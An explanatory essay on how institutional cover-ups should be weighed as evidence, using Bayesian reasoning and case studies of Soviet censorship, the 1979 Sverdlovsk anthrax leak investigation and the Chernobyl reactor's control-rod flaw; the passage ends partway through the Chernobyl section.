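# Cover-ups and Evidence: How Institutions' Fear of Embarrassment Distorts Scientific and Security Investigations

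## What a cover-up can and cannot prove

A cover-up is an effort by an institution, or by people inside it, to keep damaging information from those who would want it. Governments, hospitals, laboratories and companies have all carried them out. Whoever caused a disaster has an obvious reason to get rid of the records, so outsiders who discover a cover-up usually, and reasonably, take it as a sign of guilt. But people who caused no disaster also get rid of records, perhaps because they are ashamed of sloppy bookkeeping or are following a rule that makes every accident a state secret. Outsiders can't distinguish these cases from guilt by the missing files alone.

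*Concealment* here means withholding, falsifying or destroying information that investigators would want, whatever the motive. The *suspected wrong* is the act or accident under investigation, and an institution can be innocent of it but still guilty of concealment. In law, *spoliation* is destroying or altering evidence that one had a duty to keep, and an *adverse inference* is the conclusion that evidence would have hurt the party that withheld or destroyed it.

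### Why institutions hide things

When an institution covers something up, outsiders first think it is hiding the suspected wrong itself. Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry examined how the National Health Service came to give patients contaminated blood and blood products. Healthcare Management's *Infected Blood Inquiry final report exposes cover-up* reports that the inquiry found someone had deliberately decided to destroy Department of Health files on delays in blood screening. The inquiry was investigating those delays, so the files directly concerned the suspected wrong. The chairman, Sir Brian Langstaff, said there had been a cover-up. He did not think a handful of plotters had organised it, and called it "more subtle, more pervasive and more chilling" than that.

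An institution may also hide records to avoid a different embarrassment. A laboratory that leaked nothing may still hide its safety log because the log shows skipped inspections. American secrecy rules treat hiding embarrassment as separate from hiding a crime. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), President Obama's rules on classified information, forbids officials to classify information to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" and, as a separate item, to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". President Reagan's *Executive Order 12352 re Classifications of National Security Information* (1982) already contained both prohibitions. The repeated ban suggests a lasting temptation, but it doesn't show how often officials yielded to it.

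Institutions sometimes hide information that is accurate and does not discredit them, because of what others might do with it. The essay *How anticipatory cover ups go wrong* calls this an "anticipatory cover-up" and starts from the arguments over COVID-19 vaccines. A health agency expects its critics to quote certain statistics out of context, so it withholds them. The critics notice and conclude that the statistics must be damning. Both sides are reasoning sensibly given how little they trust each other, and each sees its distrust confirmed.

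A *reflexive cover-up* is concealment by habit or standing rule, begun before anyone inside knows whether there is a fault to hide. Soviet censorship is a clear example. *Glavlit* (Vladimirov, 1972), an account of the Soviet censorship board by a journalist who had worked under it, describes a secret index of more than 300 pages that censors and chief editors used. Unless the government gave special permission each time, nobody could publish information about earthquakes, avalanches or landslides on Soviet territory, or about fires, explosions, and air, rail and mine disasters. The rule applied even to earthquakes, for which nobody is to blame. Under such a rule, we would expect official silence after an explosion whether the cause was a secret weapons plant or a gas main.

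Vladimirov also noticed that the censors' superiors punished them only for working too fast or too liberally, and praised slow, quibbling work. Such incentives produce *over-suppression*, in which officials hide more than their superiors need or want hidden, because disclosure could end their careers.

China had a narrower rule of the same sort, under which death tolls from natural disasters were state secrets until August 2005, as Xinhua's *Natural disaster toll no longer state secret* (2005) reported when the authorities lifted it. *Chinese Government Declassifies Information on Fatalities From Natural Disasters* (2005), by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, quoted a commentary on Xinhua's website that said the toll of the 1976 Tangshan earthquake, 240,000 dead, came out only three years later. The commentary cited analysts who thought the Communist Party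 had feared that such figures would tarnish its image or set off unrest. If they were right, the rule grew out of embarrassment, but once it existed, an official could withhold a death toll without feeling embarrassed about anything.

Non-communist institutions have the habit of secrecy too. The German sociologist Max Weber thought every bureaucracy did. In a passage that Harper's published in *Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (2009), he called the "official secret" bureaucracy's own invention, a means of shielding its conduct from criticism. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led a US commission on government secrecy, took up Weber's idea before Congress. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), he reported that the US government created roughly 400,000 new Top Secret designations in 1995 alone. About 22,000 were original decisions, and the rest carried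 an earlier classification over into new documents.

Most of those secrets had nothing to do with any investigation, so the total does not measure concealment. An outside observer would want to know the *base rate of concealment*, which is how often a given institution hides things when it has not committed the suspected wrong.

### How far concealment should move an opinion

The base rate matters because of a rule from probability theory. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, an introduction to probabilistic reasoning for forensic use, sets it out in terms of odds:

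odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before the evidence

The *Bayes factor* is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Here the observation is that the institution concealed something, the hypothesis is that it is guilty of the suspected wrong, and the rival is that it is innocent of that wrong.

Suppose an observer initially thinks guilt 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that the institution is secretive and would hide evidence 95% of the time if guilty and 80% of the time if innocent. The Bayes factor is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.2. Multiplying 0.25 by the unrounded factor gives odds of about 0.30, or a probability of about 23%. Catching the institution hiding evidence should therefore raise the observer's estimate of guilt by only about three percentage points.

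Now suppose an open institution would conceal 60% of the time if guilty and 5% of the time if innocent. The Bayes factor is 12, so concealment raises the odds of guilt from 0.25 to 3, and the probability from 20% to 75%. These percentages, like the others in this section, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real institution.

| | Secretive institution | Open institution |
|---|---|---|
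| Chance of concealment if guilty | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of concealment if innocent | 80% | 5% |
| Bayes factor of concealment | about 1.2 | 12 |
| Probability of guilt after concealment (from 20%) | about 23% | 75% |
| Probability of guilt after full disclosure (from 20%) | about 6% | about 10% |

A guilty institution is more likely to conceal if it is secretive than if it is open, but the secretive institution's concealment is much weaker evidence of guilt. People who reason that "a guilty ministry would certainly have hidden this" are looking only at the top row. D'Agostini warns against a closely related mistake, confusing the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. If an observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, the factor is 1 and the observation should not change anyone's opinion, however striking it is.

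A habitually secretive institution (bottom row) would open its files only 5% of the time if guilty and 20% of the time if innocent. Opening them therefore raises the odds of innocence by a factor of 4, while keeping them closed raises the odds of guilt by a factor of only 1.2.

The open institution's cover-up supports a stronger conclusion, but that conclusion also depends more on getting the base rate of concealment right. If the base rate is 20% instead of 5%, the Bayes factor drops from 12 to 3 and the final probability from 75% to 43%. Lowering the secretive institution's base rate by the same fifteen points, from 80% to 65%, raises the final probability only from 23% to 27%.

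It is hard to estimate how often innocent institutions conceal things. A comment in the discussion under *How anticipatory cover ups go wrong* points out that people hear about the cover-ups that failed and seldom about those that worked. Most of an organisation's internal files are never made public, and investigators dig hardest where they already suspect something serious. A good deal of concealment by the innocent therefore probably never comes to light, in which case a count of famous scandals would underestimate how common it is.

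D'Agostini argues that people should update on everything they know about a piece of evidence, including how they came by it. His example is an episode of the television series *Columbo* in which the detective gets a murderer to pick out, from a shelf of cameras, the one he used to photograph his victim. A *New Scientist* article had objected that anyone had a 1-in-12 chance of picking the same camera. D'Agostini replies that the viewer has watched how the choice came about, and so knows more than the bare fact of it. Likewise, an observer who knows who hid something, when, and under what rule should update on those details as well as on the fact that something was hidden.

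### What concealment does to the rest of the evidence

Concealment is a clue in itself, but it also affects the other clues, and that effect can matter more than its own value as evidence.

Ordinarily, a thorough search that finds nothing is evidence of innocence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, examines the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and asks when failing to find evidence for a claim is evidence against it. In Bayesian terms, the answer depends on how likely the evidence was to appear if the claim were true. Let *d* be the probability that proof would turn up if the institution were guilty and suppressed nothing. Let *s* be the probability that the institution suppresses such proof. For simplicity, I assume that no proof can appear if the institution is innocent.

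If the institution is guilty, an investigator can come away with nothing in two ways. The proof may never have been there to find, which has probability 1 − *d*. Or it was there and the institution suppressed it, which has probability *d* × *s*. Added together:

chance of seeing no proof if guilty = 1 − *d* + *ds* = 1 − *d*(1 − *s*)

If the institution is innocent, the chance of finding no proof is 1, so the Bayes factor for a search that finds none is 1 − *d*(1 − *s*). The table sets *d* at 0.8 and again starts from a 20% probability of guilt.

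| Chance of suppression (*s*) | Chance of no proof if guilty | Weight against guilt | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 5 to 1 | about 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | about 1.7 to 1 | about 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | about 1.09 to 1 | about 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | about 1.01 to 1 | just under 20% |

If nothing is suppressed, a search that finds no evidence comes close to clearing the institution, but with suppression at 90%, the same result barely counts in its favour. The post *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* states that as the probability of seeing evidence under a hypothesis falls towards zero, the update from not seeing it also shrinks towards zero. Effective suppression can therefore make the old motto nearly true, though never strictly true.

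The factor for missing proof can reach 1 but never exceed it. Someone who says "they hid it so well that no trace remains" may remove a theory's penalty for lacking proof, but the missing proof still doesn't support the theory. Any support has to come from the act of concealment, which had a factor of 1.2 for a secretive institution.

The two effects multiply, provided that *s* describes an institution already known to be concealing. For the secretive institution at 90% suppression, 1.19 times 0.92 is about 1.09, so even after a full investigation the probability of guilt is about 21%, barely above the original 20%. If an open institution discloses everything and investigators search and find nothing, the probability falls to about 2%. Concealment makes an innocent institution look only slightly guiltier, but it also spoils the search that would have cleared it.

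Legal scholars have a blunter way of dealing with gaps in a record. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, considers a murder case with a motive, threats, a weapon and the accused at the scene, but no body. It suggests one simple remedy, which is to raise the Bayes factor to a power *c* between 0 and 1, where 1 means the evidence is complete. At *c* = 0.5, a factor of 12 shrinks to about 3.5. Reducing the 5-to-1 finding above to 1.09 to 1 would require a *c* of about 0.05. The exponent is useful when nobody knows why the record has gaps, but it does not distinguish a body lost at sea from one that the accused's employer cremated, which is the difference that matters to someone assessing a cover-up.

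### Reading what the institution chose to release

Most cover-ups leave the observer with some evidence, but it is *filtered evidence*, which an interested party has selected for release. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin to explain the difficulty. The coin comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The observer must then judge how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

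Yudkowsky answers that it could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The same report favours the heads-heavy coin by 8 to 1 if the speaker picked those three flips before tossing the coin. It favours the tails-heavy coin by 16 to 1 if the speaker reports every head, because the other seven flips must then have been tails. It favours the heads-heavy coin by only about 1.4 to 1 if the speaker names three heads at random whenever at least three have come up.

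Observers therefore have to estimate how an institution filters the evidence, including which conclusion the filtering favors. In the dispute over how COVID-19 began, the answer can depend heavily on that estimate. The *laboratory-origin hypothesis* is that the virus first infected people through a research accident in Wuhan, and the *market-origin hypothesis* is that it first infected people from animals sold at Wuhan's Huanan market. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, a reader objects that if there was a leak, outsiders have seen only what the Chinese authorities released, which would be whatever suited their preferred account. The post answers that the authorities were also hiding evidence of a market origin. For instance, they denied that the market had sold raccoon dogs, a suspected carrier.

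If that is right, the rival hypothesis has its own *d* and *s*, and we can no longer assume that only one side could produce proof. Unequal suppression can then matter more than heavy suppression. If *d* is 0.8 for both hypotheses and the authorities suppress both kinds of proof 90% of the time, finding neither kind leaves the odds between the hypotheses unchanged. If they suppress proof of a leak 90% of the time but proof of a market origin only 50% of the time, finding neither favours the leak by 0.92 to 0.60, or about 1.5 to 1.

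None of this justifies dismissing everything an interested party releases. Yudkowsky cautions against using "that argument was filtered" as a general excuse for ignoring unwelcome facts. A genuine document is still genuine even if a press office selected it. An observer who already knows the other side's best material also has no reason to suppose that more of it is hidden.

The seven investigations that follow include suspicions that proved true, such as the weapons accident at Sverdlovsk, and others that proved false, such as Iraq's supposed arsenal, because confirmed crimes alone could not show how often the innocent hide things. The origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved, so observers have to judge the concealment in that case without knowing how the pandemic began.

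## Sverdlovsk, 1979: a cover-up that hid a weapons accident

In early April 1979, people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city of 1.2 million in the Ural Mountains, began dying of what looked like severe pneumonia. On 10 April Faina Abramova, a retired pathologist whom a city hospital had called in, examined the body of a 37-year-old man and suspected anthrax. Bacterial cultures confirmed it the next day. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, but its spores can also infect people through broken skin, food or, most dangerously, the lungs. At least 66 people in Sverdlovsk died of it that spring.

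Pyotr Burgasov, the Soviet deputy health minister, arrived from Moscow and told the city's doctors that the source was contaminated meat. The authorities then treated the outbreak as a meat-borne epidemic. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) later reconstructed this response in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Officials burned uninspected meat at highway checkpoints, put up posters warning against sick animals, and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Fire brigades also washed the trees and the outsides of buildings, which made little sense if meat was the source.

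Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, and his colleagues spent months seizing and testing meat. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*, Romanenko had known at once that the official story was "utter nonsense", because the pattern and timing of the cases pointed to a single airborne release. Agents of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, took medical records from his office. Other local officials later told Meselson's team that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records of the epidemic.

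Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, stood just north of the worst-hit neighbourhoods. It was suspected of accidentally releasing anthrax spores.

### What was at stake

The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans biological weapons but allows defensive research, such as work on vaccines. A leak from Compound 19 would not have proved that Moscow was breaking the treaty, because the spores could have come from either a lawful vaccine project or an illegal weapons plant. The military had good reason to hide either accident, and Soviet censors, as Vladimirov described, routinely suppressed news of ordinary fires and mine disasters. The confiscation of medical records in 1979 was therefore weak evidence of a leak and even weaker evidence of a treaty violation.

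The Americans nonetheless made Sverdlovsk a major part of their case that the Soviets were cheating. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, traces how that case developed. In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report of a germ accident. Early the next year the newspaper added details of an explosion, a secret military installation and a thousand deaths. US analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had visited the city.

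A CIA memorandum from about 1980 called the evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling". The analysts counted the concealment itself as evidence, because they thought the Soviets had hidden the exact nature of the disease. The evidence also included a mistaken claim that Moscow had relied almost exclusively on military forces to deal with the outbreak. Meselson and colleagues later found that soldiers had taken little or no part in the medical response.

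### Why the meat story persuaded Western scientists

The main difficulty for anyone who suspected a leak was that people in Sverdlovsk were still falling ill six weeks after the first cases. A cloud of spores passes in hours, and textbooks of the time gave the incubation period of anthrax as five to seven days. US analysts explained the late cases by supposing that people had first inhaled spores and that others had later eaten meat from cattle infected by the same cloud.

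Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time campaigner against biological weapons, drew a different conclusion after the CIA asked him to review its evidence. He noticed that bad meat could explain the late cases without any cloud, because people keep meat in refrigerators and eat it over several weeks. He also noticed that the intelligence reports contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, which the two-route theory required. That made him doubt the sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had said. Donald Ellis, an American physicist who had lived in Sverdlovsk during part of the outbreak, had seen nothing unusual.

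Meselson thought he could settle the matter only by going to Sverdlovsk. The Soviets refused, but in August 1986 they let him question four physicians in Moscow who had dealt with the outbreak, including Burgasov. His memo of the talks, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986), records the detailed story they told. Anthrax was endemic in the region, with 156 known animal outbreaks between 1949 and 1978. After a wet summer left farmers short of fodder, the authorities sold them a feed supplement made from ground slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, south-east of the city, had failed to sterilise one 29-ton lot properly. Private owners fed it to their animals, slaughtered the sick ones without a veterinary inspection and sold the meat.

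To support this account, the doctors reported 96 cases, of which 79 were gastrointestinal and 17 affected the skin. They said all 64 deaths were in the gastrointestinal group, and that laboratories had found the same strain in ten samples of feed, eight of meat and many from patients. About 30% of the patients worked at one ceramics factory. The doctors' explanation was that the factory had received 15 cattle carcasses on 8 April and sold the meat to its workers.

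Two of the physicians repeated the account in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1988, at meetings that Meselson had arranged. Meselson called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in biology, had written after his own trip to Moscow in 1986 that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true".

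Some of Meselson's reasons were sound. The American reports were second-hand, and the same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, an accusation that investigators, including Meselson, failed to substantiate. He was also right that contaminated meat was a cause of anthrax in the region and that outsiders needed access to the city. In the PBS Frontline interview *Dr. Matthew Meselson*, he denied having been duped, saying he had only ever called the meat story plausible and had always asked the Soviets to admit independent scientists. That fairly describes his caution in 1980 but fits less well with the 1989 testimony as Wampler and Blanton summarise it.

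His argument from the late cases failed because it relied on the wrong incubation period. If anthrax never took more than a week to incubate, cases in mid-May would have almost ruled out a single release in early April. But the textbook figure came from very limited human data. In monkey experiments published in the 1950s and 1960s, which Moscow had not hidden, individual animals fell ill anywhere from 2 to about 90 days after breathing in spores. With that range, the late cases hardly favoured contaminated meat over an airborne release, and the American analysts no longer needed a second route of infection to explain them.

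The physicist's impressions were poor evidence for a different reason. A foreign visitor would probably have noticed nothing whether the anthrax came from contaminated meat or a laboratory.

Meselson also gave too much weight to the coherence of the Soviet account. The people giving it had filtered the evidence and knew which facts they had to explain. They could explain the cluster at the factory with a delivery of carcasses that no outsider could check. Meselson later said that one can "concoct a completely crazy story and make it plausible" through its design.

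At least one detail in the Moscow account fit poorly with tainted meat. Meselson wrote down at the time that no two patients came from the same household. Families generally share their meat, so a food-borne outbreak of nearly a hundred cases should have sickened some people who lived together, whereas people who breathed in spores at work would mostly fall ill without their relatives. In 1980 he had also come across a Soviet veterinary journal that named the villages where livestock had died. Four of them lay in a straight line, he recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, and he thought a highway might explain it.

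### The order to destroy the files

By the end of the 1980s the Soviet leadership was arguing about whether to keep up the cover story. Hoffman (2010) published internal papers on the dispute in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the weapons programme's institutes, defected to Britain and began describing the programme's scale. A memo of 19 December records a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes, while hinting that the military compound might be involved. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict everything Moscow had said about never having had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed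 down within a day.

The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in May 1990. On 4 December, according to the KGB, the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered officials to destroy the documents on the outbreak, including investigation reports, autopsy results and analyses of environmental samples. The decision had the uninformative title "On work on special issues".

This order is stronger evidence of a leak than the 1979 confiscations. Seizing records was routine after a Soviet disaster, but by late 1990 the government faced direct accusations, and files that supported the meat story would have been its best reply. The evidence is still not overwhelming, because the same files could have exposed other military secrets.

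It is less clear who started the lie. Meselson suspects the staff of Compound 19, whose commander was unlikely to tell Moscow that he had killed dozens of citizens. No document confirms this, but secrecy inside the Soviet government was extreme. Hoffman's papers include a letter in which the Politburo member responsible for military industry gave President Gorbachev a highly selective account of the weapons programme. Meselson also recalls that a Soviet diplomat, Nikita Smidovich, had to report the laboratory's coordinates to the United Nations but could not get them from the Defence Ministry. Smidovich asked Meselson, who had them from American intelligence and passed them on.

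Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and was now president of Russia, made the first official admission. In May 1992 he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". He gave no evidence, and Meselson, who later saw the documents Yeltsin had received, thought them flimsy. The head of Yeltsin's own committee on biological and chemical disarmament publicly doubted that the infection had come from the military facility.

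### The autopsies

Abramova and her younger colleague Lev Grinberg had kept preserved organs and tissue from 42 of the victims, along with their autopsy notes. By the time Meselson's team met them in June 1992, they had concluded that the victims had inhaled the spores. They published the findings with Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated patients in 1979, and the American pathologist David Walker in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979* (1993).

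The argument that the victims inhaled the spores depends on the route the infection takes through the body. Inhaled spores generally do not germinate in the lungs. They first travel to the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, where they turn into growing bacteria that spread through the blood. Someone who swallowed the spores should instead have the earliest and worst damage around the gut. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reports that all 42 victims had bleeding in the lymph nodes of the chest, and only 9 had it in the nodes of the gut.

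Most of the victims had damaged intestines, which helps explain why the autopsy photographs did not discredit the doctors' story. The pathologists found bleeding lesions in the gut wall in 39 cases, but judged that bacteria had reached most or all of them through the bloodstream. The same process caused bleeding in the membranes around the brain in 21 cases. In Moscow, the Soviet doctors had shown Meselson blackened nodes around both the lungs and the intestines, and had stressed that the lungs themselves were undamaged. But the spores usually germinate in the nodes, so healthy-looking lungs were not evidence against inhalation. In any case, Abramova and Grinberg (1992), in their correspondence with Meselson about the manuscript, reported an apparent primary infection in the lungs of 11 patients.

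The team could not show directly what foodborne anthrax would have looked like in the victims' tissue, because nobody had published a comparable study of people known to have caught the disease from food. Even if every victim had inhaled the spores, the team could not tell from the tissue where the spores had come from.

### The map

To find the source, the team needed to know where the victims had been in early April 1979, but the KGB had taken the hospital files. They began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. Larisa Mishustina, a member of parliament who had asked Yeltsin for an official inquiry in *A Deputy's Request*, gave them a copy. They checked the list against 61 matching grave markers, the pathologists' notes and several surviving hospital lists. They dropped three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis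 of anthrax and added one unidentified man, bringing the total to 66 dead. They also identified 11 survivors.

Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist and Meselson's wife, directed interviews with the families and friends of 43 of the dead, and with survivors or their relatives. The interviewers mainly wanted to learn where each patient had worked. The team established both a home and a workplace for 66 of the 77 patients, living and dead, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the week of 2 April. Fifty-seven were in a strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 south-south-east to the edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it, and counting them at home brought the total to 60. That adjustment favours the leak explanation, but the pattern is nearly as strong without it. Three of the remaining six patients, a truck driver, a pipe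 layer and a telephone worker, had jobs that could have taken them into the strip.

Some patients who at first seemed not to fit the geographic pattern helped investigators date the release. Nine of the 66 lived and normally worked outside the southern part of the city, but five of those nine had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. Relatives said the classes began on Monday 2 April, and one family had a diary that confirmed this. The reservists went home every evening, so they must have breathed in the spores during the day, on or after 2 April. The first patient in the study fell ill on 4 April.

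The team then looked at three-hourly wind reports from the city's airport. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 in the morning until 7 in the evening. Over the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the reports showed wind from that direction, so a chance match would have been unlikely.

Livestock deaths extended the line of cases far beyond the city. Soviet publications and local documents named six villages where animals had died of anthrax, and all six lay along that line. The farthest, Abramovo, was 50 kilometres from Compound 19 and lost seven sheep and a cow. Contaminated meat could have reached the city from any direction, so it would not explain why people and sheep were infected along the path of one day's wind.

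By this stage the team could check several of the things that the Soviet doctors had told Meselson in 1986.

| Soviet account, 1986 | Later findings |
|---|---|
| All 64 deaths were from gastrointestinal anthrax | Bleeding chest nodes in all 42 autopsies, bleeding gut nodes in 9 |
| The first animal fell ill on 29 March, before any person | The earliest documented diagnosis in an animal was on 5 April, a day after the first human case |
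| No military personnel fell ill | The dead included ten residents of the two military compounds and five army reservists |
| Infected carcasses caused the cluster at the ceramics factory | The factory lay directly downwind of Compound 19 |

Russian sceptics objected that a leak should have caused many more cases close to the compound than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a plume spreads. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind, the dose along the plume's centre falls by a factor of 40. But the plume also widens and passes over more people, so the total dose across its width falls by a factor of only 4. They never explained why nobody under 24 was among the confirmed cases. Older people may be more susceptible, or few children may have been in the plume's path.

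### How much anthrax, and what it was for

A few milligrams of spores might have escaped from a defensive experiment, but kilograms would point to a weapons factory. The team therefore tried to estimate the amount from the death rate in the factory's pipe shop, 2.8 kilometres downwind, where about 2% of the workers died. By their plume model, a person working there would have inhaled roughly one in every 440 million of the spores released. The calculation is then

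spores released = spores inhaled per worker × 440 million

The estimated size of the release depends on how many spores it takes to kill 2% of people, which is uncertain. One set of monkey experiments suggested that susceptibility varies widely. Combined with a US Defense Department estimate that 8,000 spores would kill half of those exposed, this implied that a dose of nine spores would kill the most vulnerable 2%. The release would then have been about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Other experiments put the dose that kills half at 45,000 spores. If everyone is equally susceptible and each spore acts independently, killing 2% then takes a dose of about 1,300 spores, and the release would have been nearly a gram.

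American weapons specialists thought even the higher figure was absurdly low. William Patrick, who had spent more than 30 years in biological weapons research, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the estimates, and US intelligence analysts argued that pounds of anthrax had been released. The map cannot resolve this dispute, because it is much better evidence of where the plume began than of how dense it was. It also does not show what the laboratory was making.

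The evidence for a weapons plant comes from insiders. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological warfare organisation Biopreparat, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Russian President Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the accident had happened at a biological warfare installation and that the Soviet Union had violated the convention. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats the usual account, in which workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours. Meselson told Statecraft he did not know whether the filter story was true. The Russian military has never opened the compound's records, and in 1998 one of its generals, Valentin Yevstigneyev, still denied there had been a leak. Even so, Alibek and Yeltsin both spoke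 against the interests of the state they had served, and their testimony makes a weapons accident by far the most likely explanation.

Geneticists could examine one of Yevstigneyev's arguments. He said that international experts had found four strains of anthrax in the victims, and that a single military release would contain only one. Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008), in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, used preserved tissue to place one patient's strain on the bacterium's family tree. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, sequenced DNA from the tissue of two victims. Most of it was human and only 1.2% matched anthrax, but that was enough to cover 99% of a reference genome.

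Neither victim's specimen showed a mixture of strains. Earlier tests of these two specimens had not found one either, so the result does not rule out mixtures in other patients. The strain was closely related to Tsiankovskii, a Russian vaccine strain, and had no engineered drug resistance or other sign of genetic manipulation. Its relatives also occur in the wild, so the genome alone would not be enough to tell whether the outbreak began in a laboratory or on a farm. The case shows that a weapons programme can use an ordinary natural strain, so a natural-looking genome cannot rule out a laboratory source.

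### What the KGB did not take

The KGB went after official medical files and largely succeeded. In the previous section's terms, *s*, the chance of suppression, was high for hospital records and low for almost everything else the investigators used. The pathologists still had their tissue. Margarita Ilyenko, the chief physician at one of the hospitals, kept her running count of patients and deaths at home because nobody asked her to hand it over. Families remembered where the victims had worked, and the gravestones showed the names and dates of the dead.

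The weather data were beyond the reach of Soviet censors once they had been shared. The Soviet Union, like other countries, routinely sent its airport readings to others through the World Meteorological Organization, and the team obtained the Sverdlovsk readings from an archive in Boulder, Colorado. To withhold them in 1979, a censor would have had to foresee that someone might compare wind readings with the victims' workplaces.

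Officials themselves had publicized the livestock deaths, because their story about tainted meat depended on sick animals. Soviet journals named the villages in 1980. Burgasov, who had announced the meat story to the doctors in 1979, later gave Meselson's team documents about the dead livestock, presumably thinking they supported his account. The animals had died of anthrax, but in villages directly downwind of Compound 19.

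## Chernobyl, 1986: how withheld design data misled the accident inquiry

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Ukraine. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people. That August, the same month that Soviet doctors in Moscow told Meselson that tainted meat had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths, another group of Soviet experts went to Vienna to explain the Chernobyl disaster, which nobody could deny. Their account was detailed and much of it was true, but they left out a defect in the control rods. Without that information, their foreign colleagues put too much of the blame on the reactor's operators.

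The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), or INSAG-1, in the week after the Vienna meeting. It revised its findings in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, which reprints a 1991 report by a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator. The commission, led by Nikolai Shteynberg, had gone through the reactor's design files and the earlier warnings.

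### How inserting the rods could raise the power

In a reactor, uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, and these neutrons split more atoms. Operators control this chain reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. Lowering the rods into the core should slow the reaction. An emergency shutdown, or "scram", lowers all of them at once and should stop it.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which water flowed through a large block of graphite. The graphite kept the chain reaction going, while the water carried off heat and absorbed some neutrons. When more of the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and boiled still more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient.

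The rods had a separate fault. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber to keep water out of the space the absorber left when operators raised it. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorber was far into the upper core. INSAG calls this the "positive scram" effect.

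The danger depended on how many rods started from the top. Soviet operators tracked the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorber still in the core. In calculations cited by the Shteynberg commission, a scram with a margin of about 30 rods slowed the reaction strongly from the start. With a margin of 15 rods, the slowing effect was much weaker for the first six seconds, and with 7 rods, the scram sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

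On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine spinning down could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had planned to run the test at a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts (MW), but at 00:28 the power collapsed to about 30 MW. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, and the operators had to withdraw more rods to raise the power to 200 MW. Engineers later calculated from the plant's data tapes that the margin had fallen to 8 rods, although the rules required a shutdown at 15.

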